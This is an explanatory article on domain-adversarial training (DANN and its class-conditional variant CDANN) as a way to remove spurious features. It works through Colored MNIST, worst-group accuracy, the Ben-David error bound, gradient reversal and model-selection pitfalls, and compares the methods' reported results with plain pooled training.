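# Domain-adversarial training as a way to remove spurious features, and why simpler methods often beat it

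## Spurious features, domains and the baseline of pooled training

Domain-adversarial training trains neural networks on data from several sources, such as different hospitals or cameras. While one network learns the task, a second network learns to predict each example's source from the first network's internal features. The first network learns features that make this prediction fail. The basic method is called DANN, for domain-adversarial neural network. Its class-conditional variant, CDANN, removes information about the source within each class separately. The hope is that removing this information will also remove spurious cues, which are properties of the input that predict the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Yet plain training, which pools all the data and ignores its source, often does as well or better.

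### How a network comes to rely on the background

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual illustration of a spurious feature, in which a network learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow photographs show green pasture, and most of the camel photographs show desert. The network can reduce its training error by sorting green landscapes from beige ones, but it then fails to recognize a cow on a beach. The background did predict the label in the training photographs, so nothing went wrong in the training itself.

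Something similar happens in wildlife monitoring. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) used images from twenty camera traps, which take pictures automatically when an animal passes. Each camera stays in one place, so its background hardly changes. Classification error was 19% at locations that had supplied training images and 41% at new ones.

Networks can rely on the background even when the animal is clearly visible, partly because the training objective only counts errors, so they can use any property that lowers the count. The other reason is what researchers call simplicity bias. *The Clever Hans Mirage*, a survey of the field by Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), explains that networks tend to learn the easiest predictive pattern first, and a roughly uniform patch of green is easier to fit than the outline of an animal. Traces of the easy pattern can stay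 in the network's internal features even after it has learned better ones.

Much larger training sets have not solved the problem. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 classes in front of 20 kinds of background, then tested CLIP, a widely used model trained on images paired with captions. CLIP's accuracy fell by about 24 points on average, with little change for some classes and a drop of more than 50 points for others. The editing, rather than the backgrounds, may have caused some of the loss. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested fifteen vision-language models on questions about pictures containing a misleading object or setting. OpenAI's o3 answered 85% of ordinary questions correctly, but only 50% of those with synthetic misleading pictures. The test included only cases that at least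 one of three strong models had already got wrong, so the gap overstates how often such errors happen in ordinary use.

However, a drop in accuracy on unusual pictures does not prove that a model relies on a spurious feature. CounterAnimals, an earlier benchmark, was built to expose reliance on backgrounds, but Agarwal and colleagues traced only about 7% of CLIP's errors on it to the background. About 60% came from confusing similar-looking animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

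### Domains, representations and pooled training

A domain is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one camera location, one hospital or one drawing style. The network is a function f(x) = w(φ(x)). Domain-adversarial training acts on the first part, φ, which turns an input x into a vector of numbers called the representation. People loosely call the entries of this vector features. The second part, w, is a classifier that turns the vector into a label.

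The baseline against which every method in this area competes is empirical risk minimization, or ERM. It takes the labelled examples from all training domains, puts them in one pool, and adjusts φ and w to minimize the average loss:

average loss = (1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), summed over all n pooled examples.

This formula does not include the domain of an example. Arjovsky and colleagues object that pooling discards useful information. Suppose 80% of cows stand on grass in photographs from one country and 90% in photographs from another. The link between cows and grass is strong in both, but its strength varies, which hints that grass is not part of what makes something a cow. Shuffling the two collections together hides this variation.

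Domain adaptation and domain generalization differ in the data a method can use during training. In domain adaptation, it gets labelled data from the training domains and unlabelled data from the test domain, such as photographs from the new camera. Domain generalization is harder because the method gets labelled data from several training domains but none from the test domain. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) points out that such a method has to assume that something stays the same across domains, and methods differ mainly in what they assume.

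### Three ways in which domains differ

Label shift means that class proportions change. The camera at one location might record mostly rabbits and the camera at another mostly deer, while a rabbit looks the same at both.

For the other two kinds of shift there is a precise definition from Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*. Let p describe the training data and q the test data, and let z be the value of some feature. The feature is safe to rely on if each of its values occurs in both datasets and the probability of each label given z is the same in both. It can fail in two ways. Diversity shift comes from values that occur in only one of the datasets, as when a network trained on photographs meets a sketch:

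diversity shift = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over values z that occur in only one dataset.

Correlation shift comes from values that occur in both but change their relation to the label, as grass would if the test photographs showed camels on lawns:

correlation shift = ½ ∫ √(p(z)·q(z)) Σ |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz, over values z that occur in both, with the sum running over labels y.

Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to values that are very rare in either dataset. Ye and colleagues assume there is no label shift, because reweighting the examples can restore equal class proportions.

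Real changes often mix all three. In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) trained CLIP with a small added module on African camera-trap images. Its accuracy was 84.77% on African images but 16.17% on American ones. The backgrounds, lighting and species all differ between the two collections, so we can't tell from the drop how much each shift contributed. It is easier to test whether a method removes a spurious feature when someone has added that feature to the data deliberately.

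### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built such a dataset from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They made each image as follows.

1. Assign a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, the one the network has to predict.
3. Copy the final label into a colour code, and flip the code with probability 0.1 in one training domain, 0.2 in the other, and 0.9 in the test domain.
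4. Paint the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

If the two classes are equally common, colour agrees with the label in 90% of images in one training domain, 80% in the other, and 10% in the test domain. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in every domain, because the flip in step 2 always has the same probability. The flip makes the dataset difficult, since without it shape would predict the label perfectly and a network would gain little from using colour.

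| Accuracy of a model that uses | Training domain, 90% agreement | Training domain, 80% agreement | Both training domains pooled | Test domain, 10% agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour only | 90% | 80% | 85% | 10% |
| Shape only | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The most accurate rule on the pooled data always predicts the class that the colour indicates, even when the network also has access to shape. Consider a training image whose colour indicates class 1 and whose shape indicates class 0. In the pooled data, the colour gives odds of 0.85 to 0.15, or about 5.7 to 1, for class 1, while the shape gives odds of 3 to 1 for class 0. The two kinds of evidence are independent given the label, so the combined odds are about 1.9 to 1 for class 1. Shape affects how confident the prediction should be, but not which class is predicted. ERM is therefore working correctly when it reaches about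 85% accuracy in training and 10% at test. The network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained this way scored 87.4% and 17.1%.

In Ye and colleagues' terms, this is pure correlation shift. Half of the images in every domain are red and half are green, so no colour is new at test and the diversity shift is zero. Given a colour, the probability of each label differs by 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75 between the pooled training data and the test data, which sums to 1.5 over the two labels. The square root in the formula gives each colour a weight of 0.5, so the two colours together total 1.5, and halving this gives a correlation shift of 0.75. The same calculation gives zero for shape.

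### Worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy can hide a network's reliance on a spurious feature when the exceptions are rare. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* with a dataset called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of land or water, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. The four combinations of label and background each form a group, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, had 56 of the 4,795 training images. A network that misclassified every bird in that group would lose only slightly more than one percentage point of average accuracy on data with the same mix.

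Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it is lowest. ERM's accuracy on Waterbirds was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. The gap persists in newer models. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) tested CLIP and SigLIP 2, a later model with a similar design, without training either on the task. CLIP averaged 74.5% and reached 51.3% on its worst group, while SigLIP 2 averaged 72.4% and reached 50.9%.

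On Colored MNIST, worst-group accuracy separates the two models clearly. The colour-only model gets every image right where colour and label agree and every image wrong where they disagree, so its worst-group accuracy is 0% even in the training domain where it averages 90%. The shape-only model scores 75% in all four groups. However, computing worst-group accuracy requires knowing what the spurious attribute is and labelling it.

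### Choosing settings without seeing the test domain

Training a network involves many choices that the training loss does not determine, such as the learning rate, how long to train and, for methods such as DANN, how much weight to give invariant features relative to accuracy. With that weight set to zero, such a method is the same as ERM. Researchers train many versions and keep one, and the rule for choosing it can matter as much as the method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz distinguish three common rules.

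- **Held-out training data.** Set aside part of each training domain (they use 20%), pool these parts, and keep the model with the highest accuracy on them. This makes sense if the test data resemble the training data.
- **Leaving one domain out.** Train with the same settings several times, each time without one of the training domains, and measure accuracy on the missing one. Keep the settings with the best average and retrain on everything. The assumption here is that the test domain differs from the training domains in the way that they differ from each other.
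- **Test-domain selection.** Keep the model that does best on data from the test domain. A real user has no such labelled data, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept this as a valid benchmark. They report it as an oracle, and limit each algorithm to 20 looks at the test domain, with no choice of when to stop training.

On held-out training data, the colour model beats the shape model by 85% to 75%. Leaving one domain out gives the same margin, because colour agrees with the label in both training domains and scores 80% on one and 90% on the other. The shape model wins only under test-domain selection, by 75% to 10%. A method could produce a good shape-based model during its search, and both rules that don't use the test domain would reject it. The choice of rule changes the score even for ERM, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found to reach 10.0% on the reversed domain with held-out training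 data and 30.0% with test-domain selection. Scores under test-domain selection are best read as evidence of what a search contains, since a user would have no way of finding the selected model.

Held-out accuracy is still commonly used to select models, although its weakness is well known. Validation data from the same pool as the training data can share the same spurious correlation, so *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) proposes a replacement. In *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that if two saved versions of a model disagree on even one input, no rule that uses only training domains can be sure of picking the most accurate version for every possible test domain. The proof builds two test domains that favour different versions, each consisting of a single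 repeated example, and the training domains don't indicate which one the model will face. Such domains are artificial, and the result does not exclude rules that work when the shift has some known structure.

When validation data come with labels for the spurious attribute, one can instead select models by accuracy within groups, but this requires enough examples of the rare cases. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that accuracy averaged over groups in the validation data predicted test performance poorly because the minority groups were so small. With only two minority images in the validation set, a long enough search will find a model that gets both right by luck.

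## How domain-adversarial training (DANN) works

DANN began as a method for domain adaptation, which involves a labelled training domain (the source) and an unlabelled test domain (the target). Its design follows from a theorem that bounds how much worse a classifier can do on the target than on the source.

### The error bound behind the method

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the theorem for problems with two classes. Choose a family H of possible classifiers. Then for every classifier h in the family,

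target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ × divergence + joint error.

The divergence measures how much the two domains' input distributions differ, and computing it requires no labels. The joint error is the sum of the source and target errors of h\*, the classifier in the family that makes this sum smallest. If the joint error is large, no classifier in the family does well on both domains, and source labels are a poor guide to the target.

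The proof compares h with h\*.

1. A target example can make h wrong only if h\* is wrong about it too or the two classifiers disagree. So the target error of h is at most the target error of h\* plus the rate at which they disagree on the target.
2. This rate of disagreement exceeds the rate on the source by at most half the divergence. The definition of the divergence guarantees it.
3. On the source, h and h\* disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they disagree there at most as often as their two source errors added together.

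Putting these together leaves the source error of h, half the divergence, and the two errors of h\*.

### Measuring the distance between domains

The basic quantity is the H-divergence. Treat every classifier in the family as a yes-or-no test on inputs, and find the test whose rate of "yes" differs most between the domains:

H-divergence = 2 × max over h in H of | P(h(x) = 1 in the source) − P(h(x) = 1 in the target) |.

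The divergence runs from 0 to 2. If the test that best separates the domains gives "yes" for 90% of source images and 30% of target images, the divergence is 1.2. The bound uses a variant, the HΔH-divergence, in which each test checks whether two given classifiers disagree on an input. Step 2 of the proof depends on this form. Restricting the tests to a limited family matters in practice, because a distance that compared the domains on every possible set of inputs would be impossible to estimate from a finite sample and would count differences that no classifier in the family could exploit.

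To estimate the divergence, we train a discriminator on an equal mix of source and target examples to predict which domain each came from. If its error on fresh examples is e, the estimate is 2(1 − 2e), known as the proxy distance. The last column of the table shows the bound calculated from this estimate for a classifier with a source error of 5%, assuming a joint error of 2%.

| Discriminator error | Proxy distance | Half of it | Resulting limit on target error |
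| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (chance) | 0 | 0 | 7% |
| 25% | 1 | 0.5 | 57% |
| 0% | 2 | 1 | 107% |

Guessing between two classes gives 50% error, so a limit of 57% is worthless. The bound is useful only when the discriminator is close to chance, and even then the limit isn't strictly valid. Ben-David and colleagues note that the proxy distance can only understate the H-divergence, because training may miss the best discriminator, and that the HΔH-divergence is larger still. They used the proxy to compare domains, and in their experiments on product reviews, more distant source domains led to higher target error.

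A small distance between domains is not enough for a low target error, as an experiment in the first version of this theory had already shown. In *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues adapted a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on from financial news to biomedical abstracts. With the original features, the proxy distance was 1.796, which corresponds to a discriminator error of about 5%, and the program mislabelled 25.3% of the target words. Projecting the features onto random directions cut the distance to 0.223 but destroyed much of the information about word types, and the target error rose to 56.1%. A third representation, built around features that are frequent in both domains, had a distance of 0.211, a far lower source loss than the random projection, and a target error of 21.6%. The paper ends by proposing to learn a representation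 that reduces source error and domain distance together, and DANN is a neural-network version of that proposal.

### Three networks and one objective

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) introduced the training procedure. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) gave a fuller account, with more theory and experiments. DANN keeps the two parts of an ordinary network, the feature extractor φ and the label classifier w, and adds a third network, the discriminator d, which predicts the domain from the representation.

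In the image experiments each batch held 128 images, half from each domain. Source images contribute to both the label loss and the domain loss. Target images contribute only to the domain loss, as they have no labels. The objective combines the two:

E(φ, w, d) = label loss(φ, w) − λ × domain loss(φ, d).

Training looks for a saddle point of E, where φ and w make it as small as possible while d makes it as large as possible. The domain loss has a minus sign, so the discriminator maximizes E by predicting domains well. The extractor minimizes E by supporting the label classifier and making the discriminator's predictions fail. With learning rate μ, one training step changes the parameters of the three networks as follows:

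φ ← φ − μ (gradient of label loss − λ × gradient of domain loss)

w ← w − μ (gradient of label loss)

d ← d − μ (gradient of domain loss)

Only the first line differs from ordinary training, and the only difference is one sign. If that sign were a plus, the extractor would learn features that make the domains easier to separate.

If training reaches its ideal end point, the features have the same overall distribution in both domains, a property called marginal invariance, and no discriminator can tell the domains apart better than chance. An extractor that mapped every image to the same vector would also achieve this, but the label loss rules it out because a classifier can't tell classes apart when every image has the same features.

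A discriminator's failure to tell the domains apart is evidence that the features are invariant only if the discriminator could have detected a difference. Ganin and Lempitsky's version of the argument requires a discriminator flexible enough to represent every disagreement between two label classifiers. They suggest that one could build it from two copies of the label classifier and a small network that compares their outputs. Most of the image experiments instead used a plain network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, a choice Ganin and colleagues call arbitrary. A discriminator can also fail because the extractor's features change faster than it can learn, which is one source of instability in this kind of training.

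The objective also does not penalize every spurious feature. The domain loss depends on how often a feature value occurs in each domain, but a spurious feature may occur as often in one domain as in another while its relation to the label changes, as each colour does in Colored MNIST.

### The gradient reversal layer

Standard software trains a network by computing a loss, passing gradients backward through the layers, and adjusting every parameter to reduce the loss. But the saddle point requires the extractor to increase the domain loss while the discriminator decreases it. Ganin and Lempitsky solved this by placing a layer with no parameters between the two. The layer outputs its input unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the backward pass. The discriminator, above the layer, receives the normal gradient, while the extractor, below it, receives the reversed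 one. Standard software can then carry out all three updates at once.

With this layer in place, the code should add the domain loss to the label loss, as Ganin and Lempitsky's formula does. The formula in the 2015 paper has a minus sign, which would cancel the reversal, so the extractor would learn to reveal the domain and the discriminator would learn to predict it badly.

A very small network shows what the layer does. The input is a single number, x = 1, from a source example of class 1. The extractor has one weight, a = 0.5, so the feature is ax = 0.5. The label classifier multiplies the feature by its weight of 1 and converts the result, t, to a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−t). The discriminator does the same with a weight of 2.

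1. **Forward pass.** The label classifier gives class 1 a probability of 0.622. The reversal layer passes on the feature of 0.5, and the discriminator gives the source domain a probability of 0.731.
2. **Gradient of the label loss.** With respect to a, it is (0.622 − 1) × 1 × 1 = −0.378. Raising a would improve the label prediction.
3. **Gradient of the domain loss.** It is (0.731 − 1) × 2 × 1 = −0.538. Raising a would also make the example easier to recognize as a source example.
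4. **Reversal.** The layer turns −0.538 into +0.538λ, and the extractor adds this to −0.378.
5. **Update.** With a learning rate of 0.1, the new value of a depends on λ.

| λ | Total gradient for a | New value of a |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.378 | 0.538 |
| 0.5 | −0.109 | 0.511 |
| 1 | +0.160 | 0.484 |

At λ = 0 this is ordinary training, and a rises. At any λ above about 0.70, the reversed gradient is larger than the label gradient, and a falls. With the other two weights held fixed, the step at λ = 1 lowers the probability of the source domain from 73.1% to 72.5% and the probability of the correct class from 62.2% to 61.9%. The feature has become slightly less informative about the domain, and the label prediction is slightly worse. The same step also updates the label classifier and the discriminator to reduce their own losses, which raises their weights to 1.019 and 2.013.

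### Setting the weight λ

A low λ leaves information about the domain in the features. A high λ can remove information that the label classifier needs, since the same feature often carries both. In the image experiments, Ganin and colleagues started λ at 0 and raised it towards 1:

λ = 2 / (1 + e^(−10p)) − 1, where p is the fraction of training completed.

The schedule gives 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 by the halfway point. Early on, the discriminator has learned little and its gradients are mostly noise, so the schedule lets the extractor learn the task first. The schedule applied only to the extractor, while the discriminator trained at full strength from the start.

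For smaller experiments, "Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks" compared nine fixed values of λ between 0.01 and 1. Choosing among them is again a model selection problem, because a user of DANN has no target labels to compare them with. The paper used reverse validation, which trains a DANN from source to target, uses it to label the target examples, and then trains a second DANN in the opposite direction from those labels. The score is the second network's error on held-out source examples, which have labels. This method could miss some failures, because if the first network systematically swapped two classes on the target, the second could swap them back and score well.

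### The joint error

DANN's objective covers the source error and the divergence but leaves out the joint error, which nobody can measure without target labels. Ben-David and colleagues pointed out that with enough labelled target data to estimate the joint error, there would be no need to adapt a source classifier. They ignored it for product reviews because they thought one good classifier probably exists for all products, which counts positive words strongly for a review and negative words strongly against it.

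Assuming a small joint error is sensible for reviews with fixed features, but DANN changes the features as it trains, and the joint error changes with them. If the extractor discards something the label depends on, the best possible classifier on the new features may be much worse than the best one on the original inputs. Ganin and Lempitsky correctly write the joint error as constant with respect to the classifier, but they leave out its dependence on φ. Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang (2021), in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization*, describe this as a gap between the theory and the algorithm. They mention that when class proportions differ enough between domains, reducing both source error and divergence can increase target error. They then assume that the joint error stays small, because it is unclear how much it grows in practice. The case for DANN therefore depends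 on the joint error being small, which its users assume without measuring it.

### The original experiments

Ganin and colleagues first tested DANN on a problem simple enough to plot. The source data formed two interlocking crescents, or "moons", with 150 points in each class. The target was a new sample of the same shape, rotated by 35 degrees and without labels. A standard network with 15 hidden units separated the source classes but misclassified part of the target. DANN, with the same architecture, classified every point in both correctly. Many of the standard network's hidden units followed the direction of the rotation, while DANN had no such units.

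The gains on real text were much smaller. Across twelve transfers between four kinds of Amazon product review, DANN averaged 76.3% accuracy, against 76.1% for the same network without a discriminator. Ganin and colleagues report a probability of 0.87 that DANN is the better method, but the difference would hardly matter to a user. When the inputs were features from a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct inputs from corrupted copies, DANN raised the average from 80.3% to 81.3%. The autoencoder's features had themselves improved transfer even though they increased the proxy distance between domains, so a smaller distance is not necessary for better transfer. Ganin and colleagues say this seems to contradict the theory, but strictly it doesn't, because the bound only limits the error from above.

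DANN got its best results on images. MNIST-M consists of MNIST digits blended with patches of colour photographs, SVHN contains photographs of house numbers taken from the street, and GTSRB contains photographs of German traffic signs. The final column shows what share of the gap between source-only training and training on target labels DANN closed.

| Source → target | Source only | DANN | Trained on target labels | Gap closed |
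| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 52.3% | 76.7% | 96.0% | 56% |
| Synthetic numbers → SVHN | 86.7% | 91.1% | 92.2% | 80% |
| SVHN → MNIST | 54.9% | 73.9% | 99.4% | 43% |
| Synthetic signs → GTSRB | 79.0% | 88.7% | 99.8% | 46% |

(For MNIST-M the paper prints 52.9%, but its own accuracies give 56%.)

In the reverse of the third transfer, DANN did not improve on the roughly 25% accuracy that a network trained on MNIST reached on SVHN. SVHN is much more varied than MNIST. Ganin and colleagues suggest that the transfers differed because features from the two domains already overlapped in a network trained on SVHN but were well separated in one trained on MNIST. This result is awkward because it suggests that DANN works better when the features already overlap without it and can fail when the domains are furthest apart.

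On Office, a small set of photographs of office objects, accuracy for the transfer from Amazon product pictures to webcam pictures rose from 64.2% to 73.0%. Accuracy on the other two transfers was already above 96% and improved by 0.3 and 1.4 points. Late in training, target accuracy tended to fall while source accuracy was still rising, and the fall in target accuracy was larger with the discriminator off. Ganin and colleagues conclude that the discriminator also acts as a regularizer, meaning that it reduces overfitting in general, so some of the gain may have little to do with aligning domains.

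These results established DANN as a method for domain adaptation, and some of the gains are large. They are weak evidence about spurious features, because none of the experiments contained a known spurious cue whose removal one could check. The conditions were also favourable, because DANN had unlabelled images from the test domain, and in the moons and MNIST-M experiments the target was an altered version of the source data, so class proportions hardly changed.

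### Several labelled domains and no target data

In domain generalization, no target data is available during training, so the discriminator cannot compare the target with the sources. Instead, the model is usually trained on several labelled sources, and the discriminator predicts which source each example came from. With k sources it outputs k probabilities, and chance accuracy is 1/k if the sources are equally large. A separate discriminator for every pair of sources would follow the theory more closely, but ten sources would need 45 discriminators. *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching* (Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues, 2019) uses one discriminator per source, which separates that source from all the others.

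The objective looks almost the same, but the original justification no longer applies. Sicilia and colleagues point out that the bound contains the divergence between source and target, while this version of DANN reduces divergences between sources, which do not appear in the bound. For example, an extractor trained on pictures from three daylight cameras can hide which camera took a picture and still produce features for an infrared picture taken at night that are entirely unlike those of the daylight pictures.

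Albuquerque and colleagues supply a replacement. Their argument considers all mixtures of the sources, such as 30% of the images from one camera and 70% from another. If no two sources are further apart than some distance, then no two mixtures are either. An unseen domain that is itself a mixture therefore benefits from aligning the sources. For other domains one has to add the distance to the nearest mixture. In the slightly more general form that Sicilia and colleagues prove, the bound is:

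error on the unseen domain ≤ weighted average of source errors + ½ × distance from the unseen domain to the nearest reference distribution + ½ × largest divergence between two sources + weighted average of joint errors.

The reference distributions can be the mixtures, or the larger set of all distributions that are no further from any source than the two most distant sources are from each other. Training uses source labels to control the source errors and the discriminator to target the largest divergence between sources. It cannot measure the distance from the unseen domain to the nearest reference distribution, because that would require data from the unseen domain.

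Sicilia and colleagues show that DANN may increase this distance. The more the sources differ, the larger the reference set, and the better the chance that an unseen domain lies near it. Aligning the sources shrinks the set, which can leave the unseen domain further outside. Suppose, for illustration, that the largest divergence between sources falls from 0.6 to 0.1 during training, while the distance to the nearest reference distribution rises from 0.2 to 0.9. Half of each counts toward the limit on the error, so their combined contribution rises from 0.4 to 0.5. The limit is therefore worse after successful alignment. This proves that alignment can worsen the limit, but experiments are needed to find out how often it does.

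Their remedy, DANNCE, is meant to keep the sources diverse. It alters half of the training images in five small steps, each of which makes the image's source easier for the discriminator to predict while limiting the change in the predicted class. They tested it on PACS, which has seven kinds of object in four styles (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches), and on OfficeHome, which has 65 kinds of object in four styles. They held out each style in turn as the unseen domain and chose settings without using any target data.

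| Average accuracy on the unseen style | ERM | DANN | DANNCE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PACS, AlexNet | 71.9% | 74.5% | 75.1% |
| PACS, ResNet-18 | 78.7% | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| OfficeHome, ResNet-18 | 65.3% | 65.6% | 65.8% |

AlexNet and ResNet-18 are standard image networks, and ResNet-18 is newer and more accurate. DANN gained two to three points over ERM on PACS and almost nothing on OfficeHome. This version of DANN added an entropy loss, so the discriminator may not account for all of the gain. DANNCE gained up to one more point, which fits the argument about diversity, but altering training images can improve accuracy for other reasons.

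More training domains should help, because a new domain is then more likely to resemble one seen in training. Deng, Ding and colleagues (2020) prove a version of this in *Representation via Representations*. They score the discriminator by summing its accuracy on each domain. The best discriminator scores 1 when the features have the same distribution in every domain, however many domains there are. With two domains, its score exceeds 1 by exactly the H-divergence, which they define without the factor of 2. They assume that each training domain is drawn at random from a fixed, finite collection. As the number of draws grows, the best discriminator's score converges to a limit that measures how much the features differ across the whole collection, including any domain that a smaller sample would have missed.

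*How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) also treats domains as random draws, and splits the gap between training and test error into two parts. The first is the difference between error on the training domains and error on an average domain, which depends heavily on what the model has learned. The second is the difference between error on an average domain and error on the particular test domains. These are drawn independently of the model, so matching the training domains doesn't affect which ones are drawn. Deng and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee for new domains to those within a bounded H-divergence of the domains already seen. A user can check this condition only after collecting data from the new domain.

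## The class-conditional variant (CDANN)

DANN can damage a good feature when class proportions differ between domains. Suppose one camera records 80% rabbits and 20% deer, another records 20% rabbits and 80% deer, and each animal looks the same at both locations. A feature that perfectly separates rabbits from deer also helps predict which camera took the image. If both cameras supply equally many images, a discriminator that predicts the first camera for every rabbit and the second for every deer is right 80% of the time. DANN therefore trains the extractor to weaken this feature, although it is not spurious.

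If the feature equals 1 for a fraction a of rabbits and a fraction b of deer at both cameras, it equals 1 in 0.8a + 0.2b of the images from the first camera and 0.2a + 0.8b of those from the second. These two fractions are equal only if a = b, in which case the feature carries no information about the animal.

CDANN compares rabbits only with rabbits and deer only with deer. Among rabbits, the feature has the same distribution at both cameras, so the discriminator has nothing to detect and the extractor can keep the feature. Comparing within classes can also expose cues that DANN's discriminator misses, such as colour in Colored MNIST. Red is equally common in every domain overall, but its frequency within each class differs between domains.

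### The argument for matching within classes

Li, Tian and colleagues (2018) introduced the method in *Deep Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Adversarial Networks*. They object to earlier work's assumption that the probability of each label given an image is the same in every domain, so that only the distribution of images needs correcting. This is plausible when the input causes the label. In image recognition, the label usually causes the input, as when a photograph shows a deer because a deer was in front of the camera.

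Their example is rotated digits, with each angle as a domain. Images of a 7 differ from one angle to the next, so P(image | label) changes. Bayes' rule gives

P(label | image) = P(image | label) × P(label) / P(image),

so the left side will usually change too. Matching the overall distribution of features then doesn't ensure that a feature value indicates the same class everywhere.

If the features of each class have the same distribution in all the training domains and in the target, one can pool the training domains into a single domain. Li and colleagues balance the classes in this pool, so it matches the target exactly if the target is also balanced. An earlier method from the same group, in *Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Representation* (2018), required the training domains and the target to have the same class proportions.

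Li and colleagues expect class imbalance in the target domain to do little harm when the features indicate the class strongly. Suppose a feature value is twice as common among rabbits as among deer. A classifier trained on balanced classes predicts a rabbit, but at a camera that records 80% deer and 20% rabbits, the odds are 2 to 1 in favour of a deer, so the prediction is usually wrong. If the value is 50 times as common among rabbits, the odds at that camera are still 12.5 to 1 in favour of a rabbit.

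*A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) explains CDANN's advantage over DANN in causal terms. DANN assumes that the properties that determine the label have the same distribution in every domain, and CDANN does not.

### A discriminator for each class

CDANN trains a separate discriminator for each of the L classes. Each discriminator receives the features of examples from its class and predicts which of the k training domains they came from. Every domain has equal weight, however many examples of the class it contains.

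The proof that this leads to class-conditional invariance has three steps.

1. Fix the extractor and take one class. Let p₁(z), …, pₖ(z) be the distributions of its features in the k domains. The best discriminator gives domain m the probability pₘ(z) / (p₁(z) + … + pₖ(z)).
2. Score this discriminator by the average log-probability it gives to the correct domain, summed over domains. The score equals −k log k + k × JSD, where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far the k distributions lie from their average.
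3. JSD is never negative, and it is zero only if all k distributions are identical. An extractor that minimizes the best discriminator's score therefore gives the class the same features in every domain.

With three domains the minimum is −3 log 3, or about −3.30, which corresponds to a probability of one third for each domain. As with DANN, the argument holds only if the discriminators are close to optimal.

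That is hard to achieve for rare classes. If a domain contains only a dozen deer, the deer discriminator can memorize them. Li and colleagues therefore add one more discriminator, trained on all classes together, and weight the examples so that each class has the same total weight within a domain:

weight = (images in the domain) / (L × images of that class in the domain).

If the first camera supplied 100 images, 80 of rabbits and 20 of deer, each rabbit image would have a weight of 0.625 and each deer image a weight of 2.5, so both classes would add up to 50. This weighting removes the effect of class proportions, but it doesn't guarantee that features match within each class. The cameras' weighted feature distributions would also match if rabbits at each camera had the features of deer at the other.

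The combined objective is

E = label loss − λ × (sum of the domain losses within each class + class-balanced domain loss).

Training works as in DANN, with gradient reversal between the extractor and all the discriminators. The number of discriminators grows with the number of classes, so PACS needs eight and OfficeHome needs 66.

### The original results

Li and colleagues tested the two kinds of discriminator separately and together on Rotated MNIST, VLCS and PACS. Their Rotated MNIST had four domains (0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees) with 80 to 160 training images of each digit per domain, so class proportions varied. VLCS has five object classes in four photo collections. They used AlexNet for VLCS and PACS. The table averages their results over the held-out domains.

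| Training method | Rotated MNIST | VLCS | PACS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 85.7% | 67.3% | 65.3% |
| DANN | 87.4% | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Class discriminators only | 86.7% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Class-balanced discriminator only | 88.1% | 68.7% | 66.4% |
| Both (CDANN) | 88.2% | 69.6% | 68.9% |

CDANN beat DANN by about one point on each dataset. On Rotated MNIST, nearly all of the gain came from the class-balanced discriminator, and the class discriminators alone did worse than DANN. On PACS the reverse was true, and adding the class-balanced discriminator to the class discriminators slightly lowered the average. CDANN also did worse than DANN when photographs were the unseen style, scoring 78.7% against 80.4%. Li and colleagues attribute the weak result of the class-balanced discriminator on PACS partly to larger differences in class proportions, which is puzzling because the balancing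 should correct those differences.

These gains are weak evidence that CDANN is better. Li and colleagues do not report the variation between runs or explain how they chose λ, and on PACS they held back no training images for validation. Their baseline was also low. In Sicilia and colleagues' later experiments on PACS, ERM with the same network scored three points higher than Li and colleagues' CDANN.

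### DomainBed's single discriminator

Many later results for CDANN come from DomainBed, the software that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built for comparing domain generalization methods. Their paper describes CDANN only as aiming to match the distribution of features given each label. The code trains a single discriminator, whose input is the features plus a learned vector for the example's class. It also weights the loss so that each class counts equally.

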